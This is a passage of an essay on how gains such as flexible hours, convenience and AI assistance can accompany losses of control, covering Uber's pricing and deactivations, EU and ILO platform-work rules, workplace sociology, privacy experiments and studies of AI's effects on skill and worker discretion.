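The best estimate of what drivers gain from flexible hours comes from *The Value of Flexible Work* (2019), by the economists Keith Chen, Judith Chevalier, Peter Rossi and Emily Oehlsen. They had hourly records for nearly 200,000 American Uber drivers over eight months in 2015 and 2016. They knew when each person drove and roughly what an hour's driving paid in that city at that time. If somebody drives on Tuesday evenings when the pay is $20 but not when it is $15, an hour of their Tuesday evening is probably worth between $15 and $20 to them. The economists used many such choices to estimate how much each driver's time was worth at different hours, and how much that value varied unpredictably from week to week.

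Suppose a driver values an hour on Tuesday evening at $10 three weeks out of four, and at $30 in the fourth, when her child is ill. Uber pays $20 for the hour. If she can choose each week, she drives three times and gains $10 each time, or $30 in all. If she has to commit to every Tuesday, she also loses $10 in the fourth week, which leaves her with $20.

By this method, the average driver gained about $150 a week beyond the value of their time, roughly 40% of their earnings. That was more than twice what they would have gained under less flexible arrangements. Many would have driven much less if their hours had been fixed.

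Chen and Oehlsen had both worked for Uber, which supplied the data, but the size of the result is plausible for the people they studied. Anyone who dislikes irregular hours is unlikely to drive for Uber. When Alexandre Mas and Amanda Pallais offered applicants for American call-centre jobs a choice of schedules and wages, most would accept little or no pay cut to set their own hours. On average, though, applicants would have given up about 20% of their wages to stop an employer from changing their schedule at short notice. The Uber estimate therefore measures what flexibility is worth to people who sought it out. It also holds pay fixed, so it cannot show whether drivers were getting a good deal overall.

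### What happened when Uber changed its pricing

Until 2023, Uber calculated British fares from the time and distance of the trip and kept a fixed share, at first 20% and later 25%. Under the "dynamic pricing" it introduced in London that February, the passenger's fare and the driver's pay vary separately. Drivers' weekly reports also stopped showing what passengers had paid.

Binns and colleagues got around this by using data protection law, which entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds about them. With the campaign group Worker Info Exchange, they collected the records of 258 drivers, covering over 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024.

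| | Before dynamic pricing | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pay per hour, including waiting | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Pay per hour, excluding waiting | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Uber's average share of the fare | 25% | 25% |
| Uber's median share of the fare | 25% | 29% |
| What Uber kept per hour of trips | £8.47 | £11.70 |

The pay figures are adjusted for inflation but not for fuel, insurance or repairs. Hourly pay fell by 14% if we count waiting time and by 3% if we don't. The two rates imply that drivers were busy for about 60% of their time in the first year and 53% in the second. Longer waits therefore account for roughly four-fifths of the 14% fall, and lower pay while driving accounts for the rest.

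Uber had earlier answered press reports that it took nearly half of some fares by saying that its share had "remained stable for many years". The average in the table supports this, but Uber could keep more money at the same average because it took a bigger share of expensive trips. Suppose a driver makes one trip for £10 and another for £30. At a flat 25%, Uber keeps £10 in total. If it instead takes 15% of the £10 trip and 35% of the £30 trip, its average share per trip is still 25%, but it keeps £12. Since December 2024 Uber has told drivers its average share for the week, which would not show that it took different shares of those two trips.

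Of the 114 drivers with records for the whole of both years, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more. Some of what drivers had learned about the job also went out of date. A statistical model trained on trips from 2021 explained 84% of the variation in pay in 2022, but a model trained on 2022 predicted pay in 2023 worse than guessing the average every time. By 2024, a model trained on the previous year worked well again, so drivers may be able to relearn what a trip is likely to pay. That may be harder for them, because each driver has only her own trips to learn from, while the model was trained on thousands of other people's.

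The study shows that Uber's share changed, but not how much of the fall in pay was due to the new pricing. Uber took on many new drivers in this period, according to the drivers, and demand and traffic may have changed too. The 258 volunteers are a small part of Uber's 100,000 British drivers, and those with a grievance were probably more likely to sign up.

### Ratings and removal

For *The Invisible Cage* (2021), Hatim Rahman studied a large freelancing website for more than three years, interviewing its users and registering as one himself. The site had found that its old ratings barely distinguished good freelancers from bad ones, so it introduced a score with a secret formula. Secrecy makes the formula harder to cheat, as it does with platforms' methods for catching fake reviews. But freelancers whose scores fell could not find out what they had done wrong. Some experimented to see what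 would raise the score, while others took on less work through the site or avoided clients who might harm their rating. Their reactions depended partly on how much they needed the site for their income.

A secret score is harder for a freelancer to deal with than a strict manager, because the freelancer can at least learn what the manager wants. Such a score can also limit the flexible hours that attracted people to the work. Deliveroo's system in Italy let riders with better records book their shifts first. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled that the system unlawfully penalised riders who had missed work because they were ill or on strike. Deliveroo disagreed with the ruling and said it no longer used the system.

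Software has also removed people from platforms altogether. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection regulator fined Uber €825 million over its practices between 2018 and 2022. Uber's software could automatically suspend drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings, and persistently low ratings could lead to permanent removal, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). The regulator found that Uber had neither informed the drivers properly nor provided adequate human review. Gilbert's *Uber hit with €825m fine by Dutch data protection authority* (2026) reports that Uber said it would appeal against what it called a "disproportionate fine" over historic practices. *Automated decisions* (2026), an announcement by the French regulator CNIL, reports that the case began with a complaint on behalf of more than 170 French drivers in 2020, six years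 before the decision.

We don't know how often such removals are mistaken. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those said the platform later cleared them. If so, about 15 in every 100 lost their income for a time without having done anything wrong. People with a bad experience may have been more likely to answer, but even a third of that rate would be high for a decision that stops someone's pay overnight.

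### Whether the gain required the loss

Drivers gained control over when they work but lost control over prices, information and appeals. The loss is clearest for drivers who joined Uber before 2023, because they used to know what share of the fare it took. They already chose their own hours then, so Uber did not need to hide the passenger's fare to offer flexible hours. It is harder to say that drivers lost control over the price itself, because Uber had always set it, and a public authority sets the fares of London's black cabs.

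Flexible hours did not require removing drivers automatically, either. If an employee on €30 an hour spends 20 minutes checking each suspension, each check costs the company €10. Uber might have to suspend a suspected fraudster immediately to protect passengers, but it could still have somebody check the case the next day.

Some variation in pay is probably necessary. A taxi firm that needs more cars on a Saturday night can schedule more drivers, while a platform that lets people choose their hours has to offer them more money. But Uber did this long before 2023 by raising fares at busy times, while taking a fixed share that drivers knew about.

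Unpaid waiting is different, because it results partly from the freedom to log in at any time. Too many drivers may log in at once and have to share the same number of passengers. In 2019 New York City introduced minimum pay rates that accounted for the share of time drivers spent without a passenger. Uber and Lyft responded by stopping some drivers from logging in when demand was low. Drivers who were working earned more but had less choice about when to work. A platform could instead pay for some waiting out of its own share, though it would still have a reason to limit how many people waited.

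### What the law lets a driver see and contest

The European Union's Platform Work Directive (*Directive (EU) 2024/2831*, 2024) gave member states until 2 December 2026 to pass laws protecting people who work through platforms. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, although a few other countries already had some of the rules (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*). Just before the deadline, eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft. Workers generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until their own country has passed a law, so most of the 43 million people who work through platforms do not yet have these rights.

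Where the law is in force, our driver could find out which data the software uses to price her trips, which factors matter most and how her own behaviour affects the result. She could demand an explanation of the £12 and ask for a review, and the platform would have to reply within two weeks. But the platform would only have to change its decision if it had infringed her rights. The directive also doesn't entitle her to see the passenger's fare. Some self-employed people who count as "business users" have no right to this explanation and review.

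Under the directive, only a human being may suspend or remove a worker. The EU's general data protection law, under which the Dutch regulator fined Uber, restricts decisions that software makes alone, so a company might avoid the restriction by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. The directive also covers decisions that software supports, and requires the people who oversee the software to have the authority to overrule it. A worker could also take her ratings to another platform, which would reduce lock-in.

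The directive also makes it easier for her to claim the minimum wage and sick pay. If the facts suggest that the platform directs and controls her work, the law presumes that she is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. It may still be unclear who employs her, because German food-delivery companies often use subcontractors. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) reports that the upper house of Germany's parliament wants platforms to hire couriers directly.

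The International Labour Organization, the UN agency for work, adopted the first global treaty on the subject, Convention 193, on 12 June 2026. Delegates approved it by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions, according to thenews.coop's *International Labour Conference adopts first convention on decent work*. It will bind only countries that ratify it, once it enters into force. Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights?* sets out the convention's main rules on software, which are weaker than the EU's.

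| | EU directive | Convention 193 |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the software | Data used, main factors and their relative importance | Information about the systems, with much of the detail left to each country |
| Right to an explanation | Any decision that software makes or supports | Significant adverse outcomes of automated decisions |
| Suspension and removal | A human must make the decision | The worker can ask for a review with human involvement |

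Bot Populi, a website critical of the technology industry, complains that the convention doesn't require platforms to reveal the goals they set for their software or the categories of data it uses. A driver could therefore learn that software sets her pay without learning that it uses her record of accepting low offers. This may matter more in future, because Uber's chief executive told investors in February 2024 that the company was working on "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver", based partly on drivers' past behaviour.

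Neither law gives drivers a vote on how a platform sets prices. The directive comes closest, since platforms must inform and consult workers' representatives before substantially changing their pricing software. If it had applied in London in 2023, Uber would have had to consult drivers' representatives before introducing dynamic pricing, but could still have introduced it. Britain has left the EU, so the directive does not cover the drivers in the Oxford study. They still have the right to request a copy of their data, which is how they found out what their passengers had paid.

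## Why a loss of control can go unnoticed or be accepted

A gain masks a loss of control when the gain itself keeps people from noticing the loss. Uber's flexible hours did not do this, because drivers could no longer see passengers' fares once the company stopped reporting them. Sociologists and psychologists have proposed several ways masking could happen, but some of these ideas have held up poorly when researchers repeated the experiments behind them.

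### Small choices

In the 1970s the sociologist Michael Burawoy worked for ten months as a machine operator in a Chicago factory that another sociologist, Donald Roy, had studied thirty years earlier. Burawoy recalled in Social Science Space's *Michael Burawoy on Sociology and the Workplace* that he wondered why people worked so hard for so little reward, whereas sociologists had usually asked why workers did so little. His answer in *Manufacturing Consent* (1979) was that they were playing a game.

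Operators earned a bonus for beating a quota, and they called this "making out". According to *Thinking with and beyond Michael Burawoy* (Minotakis, 2026), some were satisfied with 125% of the quota, while others were in a foul mood unless they reached 140%. Operators did not go above 140% because, like Taylor's machinists, they expected managers to respond by raising the quota.

Making out took skill and diplomacy. Operators collected their tools from a store called the crib. Its attendants had no stake in the operators' bonuses, and an operator who annoyed them could expect to wait. Cosmonaut's *Putting Labor Process in Play* (2025) explains that operators called this kind of knowledge the "angles" of a job, and that those who made out gained status.

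Burawoy argued that operators who spent all day working out how to beat the quota came to take the quota for granted. They also directed their frustration at the crib attendants, or at colleagues with easier machines, rather than at managers. He thought trying to beat the quota did more than the bonus to align operators' interests with management's.

Burawoy's account plausibly explains how a little discretion could distract people from not having more. But it rests largely on one observer in one factory, and he had no similar factory without a game to compare it with. The operators also noticed when a quota was unreasonable and deliberately slowed down. They seem to have accepted that managers set quotas while arguing about particular ones, much as General Motors' workers bargained over money and left decisions about products to the company.

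The game also can't be the only reason people work hard. Burawoy expected workers to lose interest if the outcome was too uncertain. But Casas Gonzalez (2025) found that workers at a German electronics company tried very hard to meet targets that could not be met in practice, and even organised themselves informally to do so. Burawoy later admitted he had not foreseen the attack on American unions in the 1980s. Hard work is better evidence of consent when people have secure jobs than when they are afraid of losing them.

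In *The Illusion of Control* (2018), Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues separated the feeling of control from real control by giving people a social media feed with settings that either worked or changed the feed at random. People were more satisfied with either kind of setting than with none. When the feed didn't do what they expected, they often blamed themselves.

The effect was large, about one point on a seven-point scale. Vaccaro then joined a team that looked for the cause. In *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025) had 762 Americans browse a Twitter feed for a minute. Some had a working slider that filtered posts by popularity, some had a fake slider that shuffled them, some had a button that only swapped the top two threads, and some had no control. The biggest difference in satisfaction between any two groups was about 0.13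 points. Fewer than a third of the people given the fake slider touched it. Those who did were slightly more likely to feel in control, at 12% instead of 8%. A smaller experiment, in which 123 people used their own Twitter feeds, also found little effect.

The difference may have arisen because people in the 2018 study saw only ten posts at a time. Moving the slider showed them more posts, so even a fake slider may have been useful. People in the later study could scroll down to see more.

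*Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* (Klusowski, Small and Simmons, 2021) reports 17 experiments with 10,825 participants, in which choosing rarely made people more confident unless it improved their chances. This casts doubt on psychologists' long-held view that people who pick their own lottery ticket feel more likely to win. Fake choices may still sometimes distract people from a loss of control, but these results make it unlikely that they do so reliably.

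### Feeling safe enough to take risks

People who feel in control of one part of a risk may pay less attention to the parts they can't control. Many people feel safer driving than flying, for example, although driving is much more dangerous. Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein, in *Misplaced Confidences*, tested for this effect in three privacy experiments.

In one experiment, researchers invited 132 students to join a new campus networking site and asked them 40 optional questions. They told half the students that the site would publish their profiles, and the rest that it would publish a random half of the profiles. The second group faced half the risk but felt less in control, and answered 61.5% of the most intrusive questions, compared with 80.8% in the first group. However, publishing profiles at random is odd, and some students may have trusted the site less because of it.

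Another experiment avoided this problem. The researchers asked 134 students ten yes-or-no questions about things like stealing and taking drugs, and said they wanted to publish the anonymous answers. Some students read that answering a question gave permission to publish the answer. Others had to tick a box to give permission, either once for everything or separately for each question. Students with a single box published about 25 percentage points more of their answers than students with no box, and those with a box for each question published about 36 points more. A further group could also allow the researchers to publish their gender, age and country of birth, and all of them did, although this would make them much easier to identify.

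Every student could already keep an answer private by skipping the question. The box mainly reminded them that they had a choice, and it gave them no say over how readers would use the information.

Each group had only about 33 students, and no one seems to have published a direct replication with people. *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) includes the effect in a test of whether AI agents behave like people, but it assumes the original result is correct. Related evidence is mixed. In a study of social media users in Ghana, *Examining Self-Disclosure on Social Networking Sites*, perceived risk predicted how much people disclosed, but perceived control did not. DePaul University's *Privacy policies influence consumer behavior online, new study finds* reports that the effect of feeling in control depends on how difficult people think it is to manage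 their privacy.

Research on online privacy has a mixed replication record. Masur and Ranzini closely repeated three other influential studies and found that only 32.5% of the original effects replicated exactly, although 67.5% were significant and in the original direction. The control paradox, as Brandimarte and colleagues called their result, is therefore a reasonable hypothesis supported by one good set of experiments.

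### Gains now, losses later and for everybody

In 2014 about 270,000 Facebook users installed a personality quiz, many of them in return for a few dollars. At the time, Facebook let apps collect data about users' friends as well, so the quiz obtained data on up to 87 million people. The data went to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, and most of the people affected learned of it only in 2018. Some had chosen to share their information with "friends only", but Hsu and colleagues note that Facebook still passed it to the apps those friends used. Facebook later paid $5 billion to settle a privacy case.

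Suppose a quiz taker received $2, and losing control of a profile cost its owner 5 cents. She would gain $1.95, while her 320 friends would lose $16 in total. Like the drivers who would not pay to clean their own exhaust, she would have had no selfish reason to refuse even if she had known all this, so we can explain her choice without assuming that the gain hid the loss from her. Her friends didn't notice their loss, but a gain can't have hidden it from them, because they got nothing from the quiz.

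Delay can also hide a loss of control. *Privacy and Behavioral Economics*, by Acquisti, Brandimarte and Loewenstein, describes people as unsure what will happen to information they disclose and how much they would mind. Someone who enjoys a service today and suffers for it in four years may never connect the two. This kind of masking is the hardest to test, because researchers would have to follow people for years and measure a loss that hardly any of them could feel individually.

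### Wanting only what is available

In Aesop's fable, a fox that cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster used the story as the model for what he called adaptive preferences. A person with adaptive preferences stops wanting something because it is out of reach, without realising that this is the reason. Elster distinguished this from deliberately learning to be content with what one has, and from changing one's mind after trying something new.

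He also suggested a way to tell them apart. Someone who moves to a city and learns to love it will still prefer it when she is free to return to the countryside. If she preferred it only because she was stuck there, her old preference should return once she can leave.

The sociologist Robert Blauner came close to describing adaptive preferences in factories. In *Alienation and Freedom* (1964), he compared workers in printing, textiles, car making and chemicals, and concluded that the typical industrial worker was "probably satisfied and self-estranged", a line quoted in the 1998 introduction to Braverman's book. By self-estranged he meant roughly that people worked only as a means to something else and saw little of themselves in the job. According to the review *Alienation And Factory Workers*, he found little self-estrangement among textile workers who tended machines, because their traditional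 communities had not led them to expect any control over their work.

The reviewer objected that measuring alienation against what workers expect ignores how far their jobs fall short of what those jobs could be. By that measure, the people with the least hope of control would seem to need it least. This is a good objection to the measure, but it doesn't show that the textile workers had adapted. They may have cared more about their families and churches, and might have continued to even if the mill had offered them a say. Applying Elster's test would require making that offer.

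American factories provided only a rough version of this test. A 1973 government report, *Work in America*, described absenteeism, sabotage and unofficial strikes by workers dissatisfied with their jobs. But younger and better-educated people had joined the workforce by then, so the unrest may reflect rising expectations rather than unhappiness that earlier workers had hidden.

### Maybe they think the price is fair

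A simpler explanation is that people know they are losing control and think the gain is worth more. The car workers in Luton had left otherwise better jobs for higher pay, and many Uber drivers would work far less without their flexible hours. On this view, Burawoy's operators also knew that managers set the quotas. They played the game because it paid a bonus and made the shift go faster, and they had little reason to spend the day thinking about who owned the factory.

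An experiment cited in *The Perfect Storm* (2018) supports this explanation. Alastair Beresford and colleagues let people buy a DVD from one of two online shops, one of which asked for more sensitive personal details. When that shop was one euro cheaper, almost all buyers chose it. When the prices were the same, buyers used both shops equally often. Buyers could see what details each shop asked for, but not what it might do with them later.

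People may also want some control, but not as much as possible. *Am I in Control?* (Monge Roffarello and De Luca, 2026) tested changes to the TikTok feed. Users felt significantly more in control when they had to start each video themselves, but they most liked a version that showed the videos in pages, which had less measurable effect.

*The Perfect Storm* also cites a University of Pennsylvania poll that seems to show people do not accept losing control of their data. In it, 84% of Americans wanted control over what marketers could learn about them, and 91% rejected the idea that discounts were a fair exchange for their data. But the question behind the second figure was about companies collecting data without the customer's knowledge, and people can object to that and still be happy with an open trade.

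Martin (2020) found in *Breaking the Privacy Paradox* that consumers still had strong expectations of privacy after disclosing information. This is better evidence against the idea that they knowingly trade their privacy away. Someone who gives a shop their address for a delivery has not agreed to let the shop sell it. A customer can therefore knowingly accept one exchange while the company carries out a larger one the customer never considered.

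A third possibility is that people notice the loss, dislike it and think they can't do anything about it. In the Pennsylvania poll, 58% of respondents wanted control over what marketers learned about them but had come to accept that they had little. The researchers called this resignation. Someone who only counted how many people kept using a service would mistake it for contentment.

### Who gets to say that people are deceived

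Telling satisfied people that they have been deceived can be paternalistic, because it replaces their judgement of their own lives with a critic's. The critic also often has different tastes. A professor who enjoys planning her own day may overestimate how much a machine operator minds having his planned for him.

Brandimarte and colleagues tried to avoid this problem. They wrote that there is no objective standard for how much a person should disclose, so they did not say that the students had disclosed too much. They looked at whether the students responded to things that shouldn't matter, such as a box to tick, and ignored things that should, such as whether readers could identify them. This shows that the choices were unreliable without assuming what the students ought to want. But it doesn't show which choice was the mistake, since the students without a box may have been too cautious.

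The idea of masking can also become impossible to disprove. If workers protest, a critic can say that they have seen through the deception, and if they don't, that the deception is working. Burawoy's theory comes close to this, since in Qin and Cheon's summary even some of the workers' resistance helped to reproduce their consent. He may have been right about particular cases, because an operator who slows down to protest against one quota still accepts that there will be quotas. But if both obedience and resistance count as consent, no behaviour could show that consent was missing.

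### Telling masking from a knowing trade

We can test the claim if we decide beforehand what each explanation predicts. The table shows the result we should expect if a given explanation fits most people in a group.

| What changes | Masking | Knowing trade | Resignation |
|---|---|---|---|
| People learn the full terms | Many refuse or ask for changes | Few change their minds | Few act, though many are unhappy |
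| The owner worsens the terms | They object that they never knew the owner could do this | They ask for a better price or leave | They complain but stay |
| Refusing becomes cheap | Few refuse until they learn the terms | Few refuse | Many refuse |

A good experiment on the first row would inform some people, chosen at random, and not others. Suppose researchers tell 100 of 200 drivers how much of each fare the platform keeps, and 30 of them quit within three months, compared with 10 of the others. Then about 20 of the 100 had probably been staying because they didn't know. The 70 who stayed either thought the job was worth it or had nowhere better to go.

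Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to [her]*, interviewed 40 Facebook users, without a comparison group, and found that 25 had not known that an algorithm chose what appeared in their feed. Some had thought that friends whose posts they never saw were not close to them. They were surprised and often angry when the researchers showed them the hidden posts. Months later, though, they were as satisfied with Facebook as before, and more active on it. Most seem to have found the loss of control acceptable once they knew about it, or at least not worth leaving Facebook over.

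*Are You Willing to Self-Disclose for Science?* found that making students more aware of privacy did not change how much they told researchers. The study used indirect prompts and told students nothing new, so it is a weak test of whether informing people changes what they disclose. Informing people is harder when they misjudge how much they gain, as users of AI tools often do.

The Cambridge Analytica story gave Facebook users bad news about how their data was handled. In a Pew Research Center survey a few months later, 54% of American adults on Facebook said they had changed their privacy settings in the past year, and 26% said they had deleted the app from their phones. Yet the number of daily users in the United States and Canada stayed at about 185 million. Many users evidently wanted more control, but few left, either because they didn't want it enough or because they thought they would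 lose too much by leaving.

People may accept a loss of control because refusing is hard, not because they approve of it. A seller who would lose 3,000 reviews by leaving a marketplace may stay even if she thinks its terms are unfair. In April 2021 Apple made tracking much easier to refuse by requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. People could refuse with one tap, and apps could not punish them for it. Estimates of how many agreed ranged from about a quarter to a little under half, so most people refused something that many of them had previously put up with.

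This counts against the idea that they had all knowingly traded their data for free apps. But Apple told people about the tracking in the same message that let them stop it, so we can't tell how many had not known and how many had known but given up on stopping it. Apple also offered them nothing for agreeing, and some who refused might have agreed for a euro off a DVD.

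## Measured gains and losses from AI so far

AI tools can offer people much more than a euro off a DVD, so a loss of control is easier to overlook. The evidence on ability is fairly good, because researchers can give a tool to some people at random and test everybody afterwards. There is much less evidence on control, and some of it measures only people's worries.

### Better results with AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor steers a camera through the bowel to look for polyps, small growths that can turn into cancer. Detection software marks anything on the screen that looks like a polyp. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 Norwegian doctors through about 5,000 examinations before, during and after they used such software (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 2026). The seven less experienced doctors found at least one polyp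 of 5 millimetres or more in 31.9% of examinations before they had the software and 39.5% while they used it. The rate did not rise for the six experienced doctors.

Patients gain from this too, but perhaps less than one would expect from the figures. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a research review, reports that many of the extra growths found are tiny and that doctors using the software also remove 11–39% more harmless ones. No randomised trial has yet shown that the software prevents cancers or deaths.

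In a call centre, AI also helped beginners most. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 customer support agents whose company gave them a chatbot that suggested replies. With it, agents solved 15% more problems an hour on average. The least skilled improved by about 30%, while the best became only slightly faster and did slightly worse work.

The company had trained the chatbot to favour the kinds of reply its best agents gave, so the chatbot passed their methods on to beginners. Taylor's planners had similarly collected machinists' knowledge, but Taylor turned it into orders, whereas these agents could ignore the chatbot's suggestions and followed them a bit more than a third of the time. Customers also asked to speak to a manager about a quarter less often, which suggests that agents were settling more cases themselves.

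The agents seem to have learned from the chatbot, because those who had used it still worked faster during outages than they had before they got it. In this case ability and control probably rose together. The best agents benefited less, because the company used their skill to improve everybody else's results and gave them little in return.

### What happens when the AI is gone

When the Norwegian doctors went back to working without the software, their results were about the same as before they had used it. They had not learned from it as the researchers had hoped, but they did not seem to have lost any skill either.

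A Polish study published the year before had found a loss. Four clinics introduced detection software in late 2021 but went on examining some patients without it, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025), a Stanford specialist's review of the study. The 19 doctors had an average of 28 years' experience. They found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the software arrived, and in 22.4% of those they examined without it in the three months afterwards.

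The Polish researchers compared two periods, so something other than the software may have changed between them. Zhou points out that they did not report how long the doctors spent looking, which can strongly affect how much they find. The second group of patients included more men, who have more of these growths, so that difference doesn't explain the fall in detection. The doctors found about as many advanced growths and cancers as before, so the growths they missed may have been the less dangerous ones.

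The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The Norwegian results for experienced doctors are consistent with anything from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two. Three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 examinations or fewer after they stopped using the software, too few to say much about them. The studies also counted different growths. A moderate loss of skill among experienced doctors is possible, but nobody has established it.

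Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found losses after only ten to fifteen minutes. In their first trial they paid 354 Americans $2.60 each to attempt 15 fraction problems. A randomly chosen group could ask OpenAI's GPT-5 for help with the first 12, and could get a solution by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the AI without warning. On the last three problems, the people who had used it solved 57% and the others solved 74%.

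That gap is probably much too large. The researchers left out anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, a cutoff that people with the AI could meet by copying its answers. This excluded 43 of the 163 people without the AI and six of the 191 with it. If the excluded people would have solved one in ten of the final problems, the two full groups would have scored about 57% and 56%.

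Liu and colleagues recognised the problem and repeated the trial with 667 people, whom they tested before anyone had any help. The people who had used AI solved 71% of the final problems, and the others solved 77%. In a third trial, 201 people answered questions about written passages. Those who had used AI scored 76%, and the others scored 89%. The AI users also skipped more of the reading questions, 8% compared with 1%. They skipped slightly more of the fraction problems in the second trial, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

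These results show that using AI for a short time can make people do worse immediately afterwards, but not that anyone forgot how to add fractions. Nobody's pay depended on getting the answers right, so some people may just have been unwilling to go back to doing the work themselves. The researchers also didn't test anyone a day later, when the effect might have gone.

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave some of about 1,000 Turkish high-school students a version of GPT-4 to use while practising maths. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that these students did 48% better than the others on the practice problems but 17% worse on a later exam without GPT-4. A pupil who would otherwise have solved 50 practice problems and scored 60 in the exam would have solved 74 and scored about 50. Until the exam, she would have had good reason to think her maths was improving.

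### Answers, hints and explanations

Adults learning on the job can lose out in the same way. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a set of ready-made code none of them had used before. Half could use an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everybody then took a quiz without AI. Those who had used AI for the tasks averaged 50%, and the others 67%, according to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code.

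The 26 people with the AI scored lower and gained little in return. All of them finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time, but the average time saved was too small to distinguish from chance. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and found six ways of using the assistant.

| How people used the AI | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
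| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Kept asking it to check and fix their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Had it write the code, then asked about it until they understood | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about the ideas behind the code | 7 | 22 | 65% |

People who asked the AI only about ideas took two and a half minutes longer than those who had the AI do the whole task, and scored 26 points higher on the quiz. But the groups were very small, and people chose how to use the AI, so those curious enough to ask why the code works might have done well anyway.

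The same doubt applies to the second fractions trial. About 61% of the people who had AI said they had mostly asked it for answers, and they went on to solve 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, almost the same as people who never had AI. The groups had done about equally well on the test beforehand, which makes it more likely that the way they used the AI mattered, but they may still have differed in how much they cared.

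Trials in which the researchers choose the kind of help are more convincing. Bastani and colleagues gave another group of students a version that offered hints rather than answers, and it did less harm. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* also describes a trial in which 968 people practised responding with empathy while an AI commented on their attempts. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations, enough to move an average person above about 84% of those who had no coaching. The paper adds that these trials controlled which tool people had but not how they thought while using it, so it is still unclear why the design matters.

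How people use AI also affects how they feel about their work. *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness, study finds* (Tkacik, 2026) describes an experiment by Elena Hayoung Lee, Yidan Yin and two colleagues on about 270 professionals. They told some people to write a work document themselves, some to develop their own ideas with AI, and some to copy and paste what the AI wrote. The people who copied felt nearly 20% less ownership of the result than those who wrote it themselves, but their enjoyment of the task and satisfaction with the result were up to 29% higher. People who developed their own ideas with AI felt about the same as those who wrote without it.

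Everyone then wrote a second document without help. The people who had copied were 21% less satisfied with their work than those who had written by hand all along. The experiment measured feelings, not writing skill, so it doesn't show that they had become worse writers. Copying brought a pleasant gain together with a loss, but the gain did not completely hide the loss, because the people who enjoyed copying also reported that the copied document felt less like their own.

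Together, these experiments suggest that much of the loss of skill comes from how the tool is set up or used. People could usually have kept the skill and most of the gain, just as the clerk could have kept the button for cancelling a fee.

Some lost skills hardly matter for control. *Who's in Charge?* gives the example of somebody who can no longer navigate by the stars but can still go where she wants with a satellite navigator. But a programmer who can't find errors has no way to judge whether to accept the code that the AI wrote.

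### Who decides what to hand over

Employees can't always choose to spend extra time understanding code they write with AI. The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations, including teaching, accounting and journalism, in 2023 and 2024. Among workers whose employers encouraged chatbots, 83% had used them, compared with 47% of those whose employers did not. This suggests that employers have a large influence on who uses AI, though encouragement is not an order and some workers probably welcomed it.

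The average user saved about 3% of their working time, or roughly an hour a week, and chatbots had no measurable effect on pay. Some of the saving went into new work, such as teachers checking whether pupils had used ChatGPT for their homework. Teachers who had never used a chatbot had to do this too. Newer tools do far more, so the 3% figure is out of date, but one person's use of AI can still create work for another.

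Yijia Shao and colleagues at Stanford asked 1,500 Americans about 844 tasks from their own jobs, and the workers favoured automating 46% of them, mainly to free up time for more valuable work. The researchers also matched start-ups backed by the investment firm Y Combinator to the tasks their products were aimed at. About 41% of these matches involved tasks that workers had little wish to automate. The study covers what workers want and what companies hope to sell. It doesn't show that workers have lost any of these tasks, since employers will decide which products to buy.

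British workers' discretion had been declining for ten years before ChatGPT appeared, so AI did not start the decline. There are few direct measurements of AI's effect on discretion since then. The most detailed come from programmers, who were the first large group to use AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps by themselves.

In August 2025 Anthropic surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers, who said they used its AI, Claude, for about 60% of their work. More than half of them thought they could fully hand over no more than a fifth of it. Some now spent most of their time reviewing code instead of writing it, and some worried that they would lose the skills they needed to review it well. The quiz results on finding errors give this worry some support. But the survey did not measure any loss of skill, and the respondents worked for a company with an unusual interest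 in the tool.

A later Anthropic study examined how people used Claude Code, its programming agent. New users let the agent work without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and people who had used it about 750 times did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They had shifted from approving everything in advance to watching for trouble. By Pettit's standard they kept control, as long as they noticed when the agent was doing something they did not want.

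Checking agents' work becomes harder as they produce more. Suppose an engineer runs five agents that each make 30 changes to a program a day, and she needs four minutes to check each change. Checking all 150 would take her ten hours. If she has six hours, she checks 90 and lets the other 60 through unread. She could run only three agents and read everything, but then a colleague who runs five would appear to get much more done. Although nobody has taken a decision away from her, she has less say over each change than she did when she wrote the code herself, and her manager may see only that the team is producing more.

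### Whether people notice

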